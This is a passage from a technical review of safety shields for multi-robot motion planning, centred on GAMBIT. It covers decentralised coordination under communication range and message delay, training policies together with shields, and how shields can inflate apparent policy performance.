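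| GAMBIT | Each robot in turn takes a safe primitive or its backup | Results depend on the order of the robots | Robots whose stopping trajectories conflict |
| Squires and colleagues | Commands shift as little as the constraints allow | Some positions count as unsafe although another manoeuvre would work | All aircraft, by sensing one another's states |
| Kim and colleagues | Every robot in a group brakes by the same fraction | Robots far from the conflict slow down too | Every robot in the group |
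| Central shield from temporal logic | The shield removes unsafe joint actions | Computation grows exponentially with the team | The whole team, at run time |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Each robot's own shield removes actions | An engineer must find and order the guarantees | Nobody at run time |
| Adalat and colleagues | Each robot gives up actions that its contract rules out | A search for valid contracts in advance | Robots need only know which contract applies |

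## Robots that plan separately: communication range, timing and delay

In GAMBIT, a single procedure receives every robot's state and assigns all the actions in turn. A robot that plans for itself has to check its plan against the last plans it received from its neighbours. A neighbour may have changed its plan since then, its latest message may still be on the way, or it may be too far away to communicate.

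Old information is less of a problem if robots announce committed trajectories. Each of these ends in a backup, so it specifies where the robot will be at every later time and remains correct until the robot replaces it. A replacement can cause a conflict, but the trajectories stay jointly collision-free if only one robot in a neighbourhood changes its trajectory at a time and checks the new one against the other robots' current trajectories. Without a central computer, the robots need another way to ensure that replacements follow this rule.

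### Waiting for acknowledgements

Bekris, Grady and colleagues (2012), in *Safe Distributed Motion Coordination for Second-Order Systems with Different Planning Cycles*, solved the problem for robots that share no clock and plan in cycles of different lengths. During each cycle, a robot follows the trajectory it chose earlier and plans the next one:

1. Generate candidate trajectories for the next cycle and attach a backup to the end of each, such as braking to a halt.
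2. Discard any candidate that would hit an obstacle or conflict with a neighbour's last announced trajectory, including the backups on both sides.
3. Shortly before the cycle ends, check the remaining candidates against messages that have arrived in the meantime. If another message arrives during this check, give up and follow the existing backup.
4. Send the best remaining candidate to all neighbours.
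5. Execute it if every neighbour acknowledges it in time. Otherwise, follow the existing backup.

If robot B acknowledges A's new trajectory but the acknowledgement gets lost, A brakes while B expects it to drive on. This is still safe because B has to keep clear of both A's new trajectory and A's old backup. If two neighbours send conflicting plans at the same moment, neither acknowledges the other's, and both follow their backups.

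Without a shared clock, a robot can't determine when its neighbour will reach a given point. It therefore treats two trajectories as conflicting if their paths come too close anywhere, even if the robots would pass there at different times, which rules out many safe plans.

Robots with a limited communication range must also limit their speed, so that two of them meeting head-on can still stop after their first contact. Bekris and colleagues give each robot half the available distance:

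v·T + v·T_max + v²/(2a) = (C − D)/2

Here v is the highest permitted speed, T the length of the robot's current cycle, T_max the longest cycle any robot may use, a the maximum braking, C the communication range and D the robots' diameter. The first two terms cover one cycle of driving before the robots first communicate and one after, and the third is the braking distance. With a range of 3 metres, a diameter of 50 centimetres, braking at 2 metres per second squared and cycles of 0.1 seconds, the highest permitted speed is about 1.9 metres per second.

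The researchers simulated up to 32 cars in an area one kilometre square, with a separate processor core for each car. In ten runs per setting, cars that used backup trajectories never collided. Without backups, groups of 4, 8 or 16 cars never got through a crossing of two corridors. The method worked well with a communication range of 300 metres. At 200 metres the cars kept accelerating to their speed limit and braking again, and at 100 metres the speed limit was too low for them to finish.

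Simulated aircraft were harder to coordinate because their backup was to fly in a circle, and reaching that circle could take 70 seconds. With the cars' 300-metre communication range, the aircraft had no safe speed. With a 1,000-metre range, they flew without collisions, but many runs ended before all the aircraft had arrived.

The method tolerates late and lost messages, but two robots must exchange messages when they first come into range. Each robot also needs sensors to detect a neighbour, so that it can brake if no message arrives. In the simulations, robots followed their trajectories perfectly.

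### How far a robot needs to communicate

The speed limit above applies to cars that brake. *R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) gives a condition on the communication range that works for many kinds of robot. Each robot uses gatekeeper to build a committed trajectory. The whole trajectory, including the backup, must stay within a distance R of where the robot committed to it. If robots must stay at least δ apart, a communication range of 3R + δ is enough for safety.

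To prove this, suppose robot 1 commits to a trajectory at point P₁. Robot 2 later commits to one at point P₂, when robot 1 is at point Q. Suppose also that the two trajectories would then bring the robots closer than δ to each other.

- At that later moment, robot 1 is within R of P₁ and robot 2 is within R of P₂. By the triangle inequality, P₁ and P₂ are less than R + δ + R = 2R + δ apart.
- Q lies on robot 1's trajectory, so it is within R of P₁. Q and P₂ are therefore less than 3R + δ apart.

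So robot 1 was in range when robot 2 made its plan. Robot 2 must check its plan against the trajectories of all robots in range, so it would have rejected this plan. A robot can therefore ignore every robot out of range. The third R is needed because robot 1 may be on the far side of its circle when robot 2 commits, and then turn back.

A robot may commit to a new trajectory only if it meets five conditions:

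1. It avoids all obstacles until the robot reaches its terminal safe set, for example a parking spot or a holding circle.
2. It does reach that set.
3. The robot's terminal safe set is at least δ from those of all robots in range.
4. The trajectory and the terminal safe set lie within R of the robot's current position.
5. The robot stays at least δ from the committed trajectories of all robots in range until both robots have reached their terminal safe sets.

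The fifth condition prevents collisions on the way, and the third prevents them afterwards. As in gatekeeper, a robot that can't find a valid new trajectory keeps following its old one. A new robot may join only if it has a valid trajectory. All committed trajectories therefore remain compatible each time a robot joins or replans, and safety follows by induction.

For example, with GAMBIT's communication radius of 3 metres and a separation of 50 centimetres, R = (3 − 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.83 metres. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared can stop within this distance from a speed of at most √(2 × 2 × 0.83) ≈ 1.8 metres per second. If it drives on for a tenth of a second before braking, the limit drops to about 1.6 metres per second. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a robot moving at 4 metres per second would need a communication range of at least 12.5 metres.

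Vielmetti and colleagues simulated vehicles that move at constant speed and can turn only so sharply, like fixed-wing aircraft. Each vehicle's backup was to circle. On a city-like map about 100 units square, with a range of 16 units, a separation of 0.5 and R = 5.16, no vehicles came too close to each other. In groups of up to 64, all the vehicles arrived. In groups of 128, 97% arrived and some got stuck in a deadlock. With 32 vehicles, each had on average 4.7 others in range when it replanned, and replanning took 1.4 milliseconds.

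Each setting had only five runs, and vehicles disappeared when they reached their goals, which made deadlock less likely. The safety result is more convincing because it is backed by a proof. In an empty area, a standard predictive controller that also avoided only the vehicles in range had a safety rate of 37.5% with 16 vehicles and a range of 2 units. Without a limit like R, vehicles could get into states from which no safe manoeuvre existed.

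### When messages arrive late

The R3R proof assumes that messages arrive instantly and that no two robots in range commit at the same time. Suppose robots A and B approach a doorway from opposite sides, and each has committed to stopping before it. A now commits to driving through and sends a message that takes 100 milliseconds to arrive. After 50 milliseconds, B still has A's old trajectory, so it finds no conflict with its own plan to drive through and commits too. Both plans passed the check, but the robots would collide if they followed them. When the messages arrive, the robots may still have room to avoid each other, but this is not guaranteed.

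Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MADER*, solved this problem by making each robot wait before it commits. The robot follows its old trajectory during all of these steps:

1. Compute a new trajectory that avoids all those received from other robots.
2. Check it against any trajectories that arrived during the computation.
3. Announce it as tentative.
4. For a fixed waiting time, keep checking it against every new message.
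5. If there is a conflict, discard it and start again. Otherwise, commit to it and announce this.

Other robots have to avoid both the old trajectory and the tentative one until they learn which of them the robot has chosen.

The method is safe if no message takes longer than the waiting time. Suppose A and B announce conflicting trajectories, A first. A's message then reaches B before B's waiting time ends, so B discovers the conflict and discards its plan. In the doorway example, B would have stayed on its old trajectory and stopped.

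Kondo and colleagues tested this in simulation with ten drones that swapped places across a circle. They ran 100 simulations for each added delay and set the waiting time 75 milliseconds longer than that delay. The table shows the share of simulations without a collision.

| Added delay | Robust MADER | MADER (no waiting) | EDG-Team | EGO-Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100% | 95% | 100% | 34% |
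| 50 ms | 100% | 92% | 100% | 27% |
| 100 ms | 100% | 87% | 99% | 27% |
| 200 ms | 100% | 72% | 99% | 48% |
| 300 ms | 100% | 70% | 99% | 29% |

MADER had collisions even without added delay because the simulation delayed messages slightly. EDG-Team did almost as well as Robust MADER, but it switches to a central planner in crowded areas. Robust MADER's 100% collision-free result confirms its theorem under the theorem's own conditions, since the tests always used a long enough waiting time.

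Waiting also makes trips longer. In another test, with ten moving obstacles and a delay of 50 milliseconds, the average trip took 15.8 seconds with Robust MADER and 10.5 seconds with MADER. MADER avoided collisions in 99% of those simulations.

Real networks can break the condition on delay. In flights with up to six drones that communicated directly with one another, messages took 49.8 milliseconds on average and up to 483 milliseconds. The waiting time was 50 milliseconds, so the condition failed about a quarter of the time. The drones didn't collide, but the proof didn't apply during those periods. To cover the slowest message, each drone would have had to wait almost half a second before every change of plan.

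Lost messages are another problem. In Robust MADER, a robot goes ahead if it receives no objection, so a lost message can lead to a collision. In Bekris and colleagues' method, a robot goes ahead only if it receives an acknowledgement, so it brakes if a message is lost. This is safer, but robots on a poor network would brake often.

### Delays outdoors and on busy networks

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) reports delays measured with eight drones outdoors. Every half second, each drone computed a box meant to contain all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, and sent it to the others. A drone that received a box overlapping its own braked and hovered. When the researchers tested this by ordering all eight drones to fly to the same point, the drones detected the danger and braked in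 time.

Computing a box took about 5 milliseconds and checking one took less than 1, but sending one took 300 to 600 milliseconds on average in one flight. In later flights, each drone's slowest message took between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds. Each box covered four seconds, and the drones ignored it after that. A box that took 2.8 seconds to arrive was still valid, but only for the next 1.2 seconds. In that time, two drones flying at each other at their top speed of 10 metres per second would close a gap of 24 metres. A drone didn't brake just because a message was missing, so the method offers no guarantee when the network fails.

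The drones' small computers could have handled a swarm of 3,968 if processing time were the only limit. Phillips and colleagues expect the radio network to fail at a much smaller swarm size, because more drones send more messages, which interfere with one another.

Indoor networks can be faster. *Socially Consistent Multi-Robot Navigation Using Decoupled Planning and Trajectory Coordination* (2026) reports delays of less than 100 milliseconds between mobile robots that exchanged paths over Wi-Fi. But safety depends on the slowest messages, and resending lost data, the usual remedy, makes these slower. *Bringing Network Coding into Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) simulated a vehicle that had to receive a warning in time to abandon an overtaking manoeuvre. The warning was much more likely to arrive in time when the network sent extra coded data from the start, which let the receiver reconstruct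 lost packets, than when it resent them.

Delay can also make plans worse without making them unsafe. In one common approach, robots work out a joint plan by repeatedly exchanging proposals and averaging them. *Delay-Aware Distributed Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (Tajbakhsh, Saravanos et al., 2025) found that this works badly under delay because the average weights old and new proposals equally, so outdated information looks like real disagreement. Giving recent proposals more weight improved the plans, but the robots would still need to check them before committing.

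### Planning without messages

Robots can avoid communication delays by relying on sensors. *RLSS* (Şenbaşlar, Hönig and Ayanian, 2023) describes a planner that needs only the positions and shapes of nearby robots and obstacles. Each robot computes a dividing plane between itself and each neighbour, and stays on its own side until it next replans. Since both robots use the same rule and the same positions, they compute the same plane without exchanging messages. For two equal discs with centres 1.2 metres apart, the plane lies halfway between them and leaves each robot 35 centimetres of free space.

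This works only if the robots sense one another perfectly and replan at the same instant. If A computes the plane now and B computes it after moving for 50 milliseconds, they get different planes, and the areas assigned to them may overlap. Şenbaşlar and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause collisions when robots are close together, and suggest treating robots as larger than they are to allow for the largest possible time difference. Robots that don't exchange plans therefore still need synchronised clocks or a wider margin.

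The guarantee also holds only when the planner finds a trajectory. In the tests, it failed about once in 10,000 attempts. At that rate, eight robots that each replan ten times a second would have a failure about every two minutes. A failure does not necessarily cause a collision, but unlike GAMBIT, the planner has no certified backup for these cases.

An earlier version of the planner failed in about 3% of attempts, and in those cases it allowed robots to violate the safety constraints slightly. Şenbaşlar, Hönig and Ayanian (2021), in a shorter paper also titled *RLSS*, compared it with a planner whose robots exchange their intended paths. They counted collisions every hundredth of a second, so one long collision counted many times. With 48 robots and no obstacles, the count was 46 for RLSS and 1,633 for the other planner. The comparison doesn't show that communication is harmful, because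 the other planner always treated safety as a soft constraint. Its robots travelled slightly less, a total of 340 metres compared with 358, because they knew where the others were going and could use the space better.

### What GAMBIT would need

Jain and colleagues describe GAMBIT as "amenable to decentralised deployment" because its policy uses only local information. This is plausible for the policy, but their safety theorems assume a shield with instant access to every robot's state and backup trajectory. To guarantee safety in a decentralised deployment, they would need a shield that works over a real network.

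Range is easier to handle than timing or delay. All robots replan in the same timestep, so none has moved away from the point where it made its plan, and the third R in R3R's condition isn't needed. The range only has to cover both robots' stopping trajectories and the required separation. A range of 3 metres is enough at speeds up to about 1.85 metres per second, even if both robots first accelerate towards each other for one timestep. At 2 metres per second, they would need about 3.3 metres. GAMBIT would therefore need a speed limit or a longer range for its shield.

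Timing is harder, because separate robots must exchange a message and a reply for each request to make room. At the average delay Kondo and colleagues measured, one exchange would take up the whole timestep of a tenth of a second, and a chain of requests would take several timesteps. The robots would also need synchronised clocks.

A GAMBIT robot can't wait longer for confirmation without braking, because its certified trajectory contains only one timestep of driving before the braking starts. If confirmation took 0.3 seconds, the robot would already have been braking for 0.2 seconds. To keep driving while it waits, it would need trajectories that delay braking, as in gatekeeper, or longer motion primitives, which Jain and colleagues say their framework allows.

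The policy also needs time to pass messages between neighbours, which it does in several rounds, one for each communication layer in its network. *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning* (2026) tested a similar planner that used two rounds and updated its plans every half second. It coped with delays of up to 0.1 seconds per round, or 0.2 in total, but did noticeably worse when the total delay approached the time between updates. GAMBIT replans five times as often, so it would probably tolerate much less delay. With a sound shield, longer delays would make the robots slower or less coordinated but not unsafe.

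One possible design would drop the requests. Each robot would check its preferred trajectory against its neighbours' current ones, announce it, and continue on its backup until they had all acknowledged it. This would preserve safety, but robots could not make others move aside, as PIBT does to clear a blocked corridor. If the requests were kept, a robot that had agreed to make room for one neighbour would have to refuse all other requests until it learned whether that neighbour had gone ahead. If the neighbour's message were lost, the robot would have to stay clear of both trajectories the neighbour might be following.

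## Training a policy together with its shield

CS-PIBT works with policies that were trained without it. For example, it sharply improved MAGAT's performance on a grid without any retraining. Jain and colleagues run GAMBIT's shield during training as well, so robots never collide while the policy is learning. The policy doesn't have to learn from crashes that they are bad, but it also learns less about its own mistakes because the shield corrects them before they have consequences.

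### From demonstrations to practice

GAMBIT's policy is a *graph neural network*, a network that treats each robot as a node in a graph and passes messages along the links between nearby robots. It has about 1.4 million adjustable parameters, which is small by current standards. Each robot's map of its surroundings has 11 by 11 cells, each 25 centimetres wide, so it shows obstacles up to about 1.4 metres away on every side. Jain and colleagues trained the network in three stages:

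1. A variant of the central planner db-LaCAM produced 60,000 demonstrations with four robots each, on two types of map with obstacles. This took 22 hours with 24 runs in parallel, or about half a minute of computing per demonstration.
2. In *imitation learning*, the network learned to give a high probability to the primitive that the planner had chosen in each situation. This took about 40 hours on a graphics processor (GPU).
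3. In reinforcement learning, the robots practised under the shield and the network adjusted its probabilities according to the reward. This took another 25 GPU hours.

Imitation gives the policy a good starting point, but it has limits. The planner has access to every robot's future path, while the policy has information only about its surroundings and neighbours. The planner's demonstrations also may not show how to recover from awkward positions caused by an imperfect policy or by the shield braking a robot. In the third stage, the policy encounters these positions and learns from what happens next.

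The reward in the third stage has two main parts. The team gets a bonus for reaching its goals, with a weight of 5, and loses 0.01 in each timestep for every robot that is not yet at its goal. A robot that arrives ten seconds late therefore reduces the team's reward by 1, before discounting. The team can benefit when one robot delays itself to help others. If a robot backs out of a gap and arrives two seconds later, but this lets three others each arrive two seconds earlier, the team loses 0.2 and gains 0.6.

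The reward has no collision penalty because the shield prevents every collision, so the penalty would always be zero. Jain and colleagues did add a penalty for overrides, which applies when the policy's choice differs from the action the shield assigns. They were concerned that the shield's corrections would weaken the signal the policy learns to coordinate from.

This override penalty resembles the collision penalties discussed at the start, but its size matters much less. Setting it too low only makes the shield intervene more often, whereas robots crash if a collision penalty is too low.

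### What the ablations show

In an *ablation*, researchers remove part of a system to find out how much it contributes. Jain and colleagues tested four reduced versions of GAMBIT:

| Version | How it ranks primitives | Shield | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GAMBIT | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | In practice and tests | High in all scenarios |
| No reinforcement learning | Imitation only | In tests | Lower |
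| No imitation | Reinforcement learning only | In practice and tests | Lower |
| No learning | Hand-written greedy rule | In tests | Substantially lower |
| No shield | Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a collision penalty | None | Poor |

The version without imitation trained until it stopped improving, which took about 65 hours. Both learning stages together used the same GPU time, so lack of training probably doesn't explain its lower success rate. A more likely reason is that untrained robots seldom all reach their goals, so they rarely receive the bonus.

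The three versions that keep the shield differ only in how they rank primitives, so comparing them gives good evidence that learning helps and that each stage contributes something the other doesn't.

The version without a shield is harder to interpret because it differs from full GAMBIT in three ways. The robots trained without a shield, their reward included a collision penalty, and nothing corrected their choices in the tests. Jain and colleagues conjecture that a navigation policy normally has to learn both to reach goals and to avoid collisions, and that the shield largely takes over collision avoidance, leaving the policy free to learn coordination. Their experiment is consistent with this, but the result would probably have been the same if the shield had no effect on learning.

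A team of robots makes so many decisions that even rare bad choices soon cause a test without a shield to fail. A shield switched on only for the test would prevent these failures, even if the policy had learned nothing different.

MAGAT's improvement under CS-PIBT shows how large this effect can be. Jain and colleagues could test their conjecture by adding a shield to the policy that was trained without one. If it did almost as well as full GAMBIT, the shield would help mainly by correcting actions. If it did much worse, training under the shield would matter too, although the difference in reward would still need a separate test.

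Evidence from single robots and agents is mixed. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a similar explanation for an agent that had to escape an adversary on a small grid. It argues that the shield let the agent concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error how to get away. But in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), when the best action was safe anyway, policies trained with unmodified shields did worse than those trained without a shield, mainly because the shield removed part of the learning signal.

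### Which action deserves the credit?

Suppose a robot is approaching a wall and its policy gives accelerating a probability of 60%, coasting 30% and braking 10%. The policy picks accelerating, but the shield replaces it with coasting, and the result is better than expected. Should training make accelerating more likely, because the policy chose it, or coasting, because the robot did it?

A typical policy network gives each action k a score zₖ and converts the scores into probabilities πₖ, which are proportional to e to the power of zₖ. If training credits action a with the outcome, each score changes by

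Δzₖ = η·A·(1[k = a] − πₖ)

Here A is the *advantage*, meaning how much better the outcome was than expected. The learning step has size η, and 1[k = a] is 1 for the credited action and 0 for all others. A positive advantage makes the credited action more likely and the others less likely.

Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to assign the credit. The table applies them to the robot at the wall, with η·A set to 1 to make the changes easy to see. Any penalty is large enough to turn the advantage from 1 to −1. The last row shows *masking*, in which the shield removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses.

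| What training credits | Accelerate | Coast | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| The proposed action ("naive") | 74% | 18% | 7% |
| The proposed action, with a penalty | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| The executed action | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| Both the penalised proposal and the executed action | 19% | 72% | 9% |
| Coasting, chosen under a mask | 56% | 36% | 7% |

The naive method makes the robot more likely to propose an action that the shield has just rejected. This is reasonable as long as the shield is always there. If the shield replaces accelerating with coasting, the robot can coast by proposing to accelerate. But the policy learns from the results of its proposals after the shield has changed them, so it may never learn that accelerating would have been dangerous.

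One remedy is to credit the executed action, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the *critic*, the network that estimates future reward, on executed actions. But many methods for training the policy itself are *on-policy*, which means they assume that actions occur as often as the policy's probabilities imply. If the shield always moves on to the policy's next choice, this robot coasts 75% of the time, although the policy gives coasting a probability of only 30%. Krasowski and colleagues therefore consider executed actions a better fit for *off-policy* methods, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. GAMBIT uses an on-policy method, a multi-robot version of proximal policy optimisation.

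*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) largely avoids the problem by training the policy in a learned model of how the robot moves. The real robot always runs under a shield, and its movements provide the data for this model. The policy trains without a shield, so the simulated robot executes whatever action the policy proposes. If the simulated robot does something unsafe, the run ends and it earns no further reward. The method works only as well as the model, and Goodall and Belardinelli keep the simulated runs short because errors build up.

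### Masking, replacement and penalties

Krasowski and colleagues divide provably safe methods into three groups. *Masking* lets the policy choose only from safe actions. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe proposed action for another, such as a random safe action or the first step of a backup trajectory. *Projection* executes the safe action closest to the proposed one, as filters based on barrier functions do.

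Masking gives the cleanest learning signal because the proposed and executed actions are always the same. The mask sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and rescales the rest, so the robot at the wall would coast with probability 75% and brake with probability 25%. However, the shield has to determine which actions are safe before the policy chooses one. It can do this for obstacles, but in a team, the safe actions also depend on what the other robots are about to do, so the robots would have to choose one after another, each with a new mask.

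GAMBIT has nearly the same effect as masking. If a single robot draws its list of primitives one at a time, in proportion to the policy's probabilities, and executes the first safe one, it coasts and brakes exactly as often as it would under a mask. The policy may still learn differently, because GAMBIT penalises rejected choices while a mask prevents the policy from making them.

When the shield replaces unsafe actions with a fixed backup, the robot practises that backup far more often than the policy would choose it and gains little experience of the alternatives. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones adds variety but makes it harder for the robot to use what it has already learned.

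A less obvious problem with projection is that it can turn different proposals into the same action, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls *action aliasing*. Suppose a filter limits a robot's acceleration to 1 metre per second squared, and the best choice would be 0.5. If the policy proposes 2, 1.9 or 1.5, the robot accelerates at 1 and the reward is the same. An accurate critic therefore assigns the same value to every proposal above 1. Its slope there is zero, so a policy that follows the slope doesn't lower its proposal and never reaches 0.5.

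Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with such a filter. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, so the critic judges proposals and its values become flat, as in the example. The second treats it as the last layer of the policy, so the critic judges only executed actions. The flat region is then in the filter itself, because a small change in the proposal doesn't change the executed action. They prove that the best achievable result is the same either way, but in their experiments aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. One reason may be that a real critic is never perfect, and its errors can leave some slope where its values should be flat.

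A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

h = w·|u − u_safe|²

Here u is the proposed command, u_safe is the executed one, and w sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the penalty is w for a proposal of 2, w/4 for 1.5, and zero for 1 or less. This pushes the policy to lower its proposal to 1, and from there the ordinary reward can guide it to 0.5. The penalty also changes the goal of training, so the policy may avoid useful actions near the limit to keep from triggering the filter.

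In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, replacement did best on average across five learning algorithms, and adding a penalty for interventions improved the results further. This supports the choices in GAMBIT only indirectly, because the tasks were balancing a pendulum and stabilising a single quadrotor, where no other robot could cause an override.

In a team, the effect of an override penalty depends on why the shield intervened. Suppose robots A and B both propose to drive through a doorway, and the shield processes A's proposal first. It then overrides B, whose proposal would have been safe if A had waited. Penalizing B may teach it to anticipate A, which is the kind of coordination Jain and colleagues want, and B can learn this because the robots exchange messages. But if B can't predict what A will do, the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to hold back, even when the doorway is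 free. The penalty for late arrival discourages this, so the outcome depends on the relative weights of the two penalties. None of the ablations removes the override penalty, so its effect on GAMBIT is unknown.

GAMBIT's shield uses the same rules throughout training, but in *RECREG* (2026) the backup policy learns at the same time as the task policy. As the backup improves, the shield permits more actions, so the task policy has to adapt to a changing shield.

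### How much of the success belongs to the policy?

A good shield can make a mediocre policy look excellent. Veerapaneni, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *Work Smarter Not Harder* while testing whether a simple network could learn to coordinate agents on grids if it had enough expert demonstrations. Their largest dataset had more than 700,000 examples, each with the positions and next moves of up to 1,000 agents.

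With the naive shield, more data helped on some maps, but the results remained poor on most. When the same trained networks ran with CS-PIBT instead, the amount of data hardly affected the success rate. A network trained for four minutes on about a hundredth of the data solved as many problems as one trained for half an hour on all of it. It also did far better than EPH, a leading policy at the time, which took 20 hours to train. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, since EPH had trained only on maps with random obstacles, but EPH did badly on those maps too.

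Veerapaneni and colleagues were cautious about crediting their network for its results. The network receives the distance to the goal and a marker for the moves that reduce it. If it learned only to prefer those moves, it would behave exactly like plain PIBT when combined with CS-PIBT. Its results did closely follow PIBT's from map to map. Its paths were also longer than PIBT's, even though the expert it imitated found much shorter ones. This suggests that the network learned mostly greedy behaviour and that the shield provided much of the coordination.

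In the most common failures, an agent rested at its goal and blocked another agent, which moved back and forth in front of it. To avoid this, the first agent would have had to wait somewhere else before entering its goal, and a shield that resolves conflicts one timestep at a time can't plan that. Giving the network extra demonstrations that started from positions it had reached under CS-PIBT made little difference.

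None of these networks was trained with the shield, because that would have slowed training considerably. The large improvement therefore came from correcting actions during the tests. This weakens the case for Jain and colleagues' conjecture, although robots with momentum may differ from agents on a grid.

Goodall and Belardinelli report a more extreme case, in which they tested their shield on a simulated robot that had to hop forward without falling. The robot earned one point for every timestep in which it stayed upright and healthy, plus points for forward speed. Over 1,000 timesteps it scored 1,000 points and never violated a safety limit, but the shield intervened in every timestep, so a simple hand-designed controller earned all the points and the learned policy never controlled the robot. A method without a shield scored 1,005 points and was not always safe. A reader who saw only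 the scores would conclude that the shielded policy had learned the task almost perfectly.

The learned policies were also run without the shield. At the end of training, they still behaved unsafely on their own, although the robots were safe with the shield.

### When the shield makes things worse

A shield can also make a policy perform worse. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues, 2026) introduced LC-MAPF, a policy in which agents exchange four rounds of messages before each move. The paper compared LC-MAPF and four other policies with and without the CS-PIBT shield. The shield usually helped, but it lowered the success rate of the policy MAPF-GPT-85M on mazes with few agents.

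The researchers suspect that the policy's memory causes the failures. MAPF-GPT-85M takes each agent's recent actions as part of its input. In its training data, an expert planner had chosen all of these actions. Under CS-PIBT, some come from the shield instead, so the policy may receive a history unlike any in its training and choose badly at the next timestep. The shield may then override it again. Vyaltsev and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for the failures with few agents, where the shield has few conflicts to resolve and so helps less.

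GAMBIT is less exposed to this problem because its policy takes the robot's current velocity as input but not a list of past actions, and the final stage of its training includes the shield's overrides. A policy trained only by imitation could still end up in unfamiliar positions.

The shield also changed which policy looked best. On maps with random obstacles, MAPF-GPT-85M solved the most problems under CS-PIBT. HMAGAT solved the fewest, but its solutions had the lowest typical cost. Without CS-PIBT, LC-MAPF had matched or beaten all the others in success rate. Vyaltsev and colleagues warn that such comparisons can make the shield's contribution look like the policy's, and they left CS-PIBT out of their main tests.

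Even those tests involved shielding, because the simulator replaced every colliding move with a wait, as the naive shield does. The table shows LC-MAPF's results on a warehouse map without CS-PIBT, averaged over 128 problems for each number of agents.

| Agents | Success rate | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 5 |
| 96 | 100% | 79 |
| 160 | 100% | 487 |
| 192 | 94% | 1,175 |

A run lasted at most 128 timesteps, so runs with 192 agents averaged more than nine collisions per timestep. The simulator resolved them all, and most of these runs still counted as successes, but on a real warehouse floor the first collision might have ended the run.

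### Measuring the two separately

A fair evaluation would start by running the same trained policy with the full shield, with the naive shield, and with no shield, counting the first collision as a failure. The gap between the results would show how much the policy depends on the shield, which matters if engineers later change the shield, for example by enlarging the safety margins or by leaving out requests between robots to save communication time. A large gap wouldn't mean the policy is bad, because GAMBIT's reward contains no collision penalty and nobody intends to run the policy unprotected. Apart from the penalty for overrides, the policy has little reason to avoid collisions.

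Researchers also need to test the shield with a trivial policy to see how much the learned policy adds. Veerapaneni and colleagues argue that every study with CS-PIBT should include plain PIBT for this reason. Jain and colleagues ran the equivalent test by combining their shield with a greedy rule. GAMBIT clearly outperformed that combination, which is the best evidence that its policy has learned something the shield doesn't provide.

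Override rates would show how often the shield replaces the policy's actions, which success rates don't measure. In Goodall and Belardinelli's hopping test, the override rate was 100%, so the policy had contributed nothing. A low rate is harder to interpret, because a policy that always proposes to brake would rarely be overridden, but its robot would never reach its goal. The rate is also more useful if researchers break it down by cause. In GAMBIT, frequent rejections because of obstacles would mean that the policy had not learned to use its own map, while frequent conflicts with other robots would suggest poor coordination. Jain and colleagues report none of these rates, so we don't know how often GAMBIT's robots carry out the policy's first choice.

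## Crowded spaces: deadlock, livelock and scale

GAMBIT's safety theorems do not guarantee that robots reach their goals. A policy that kept eight robots parked would satisfy the theorems indefinitely, because each robot's backup trajectory is to stay where it is and no two of these backups collide. Trained policies do propose movement, but a shield rejects more of it as the space gets more crowded. Under MAMPS, for example, far fewer robots reached their goals with four robots than with three.

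### Braking distances can fill a gap

Suppose robots with a radius of 25 centimetres drive in single file along an aisle just wide enough for one. They travel at 3 metres per second, with 1.5 metres between their centres. Robot A, the same size, is parked in a side opening right at the edge of the aisle and needs to cross. The gaps between passing robots are 1 metre long, twice A's width.

The shield never lets A in. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 2.25 metres to stop from this speed. This is more than the spacing between robots, so at every moment at least one robot is too close to the opening to stop before it. Even A's shortest possible movement, one timestep of acceleration followed by braking, takes it 2 centimetres forward into that robot's path. The shield tries to move the other robot out of the way, but this fails because that robot can't brake any harder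 and the walls leave no space to swerve. A therefore stays where it is for as long as the traffic keeps circulating.

The shield correctly stops A from crossing, since a robot passes every half second and A would need about a second to cross from a standstill. A robot further back could slow down and open a longer gap, but the shield never makes it do so, because that robot's braking path ends before the opening and so doesn't conflict with A's. Priority inheritance applies only to robots already in A's way, and at this speed they can no longer get out of it. The policy therefore has to learn to slow robots down in advance.

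Requests work better at low speed. If two robots have stopped face to face in the aisle, the one that chooses first can propose to move forward, and the shield then makes the other back away, provided there is free space behind it.

### GAMBIT against other planners

Jain and colleagues measured how often whole teams arrive. They prepared 32 test instances with teams of 4 to 32 robots, in four scenarios:

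- *Empty* is a flat floor without obstacles, with random starts and goals.
- *Blocked Random* places a small wall across the straight line from each robot's start to its goal.
- *Forest* has regularly spaced obstacles with many narrow passages between them.
- *Conveyor* has a layout that GAMBIT's policy never saw in training.

Blocked Random and Forest also had three-dimensional versions. *Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Diffusion Models* (Shaoul, Mishani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original Conveyor map and MMD, one of the planners compared. Each planner had one minute per instance, and a run counted as a success only if every robot reached its goal.

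| Planner | How it works | Scenarios | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVO | Each robot avoids its neighbours' velocity obstacles | Empty | Struggled in dense instances |
| EGO-Swarm | Each drone plans its own trajectory | Three-dimensional ones | Struggled in dense instances |
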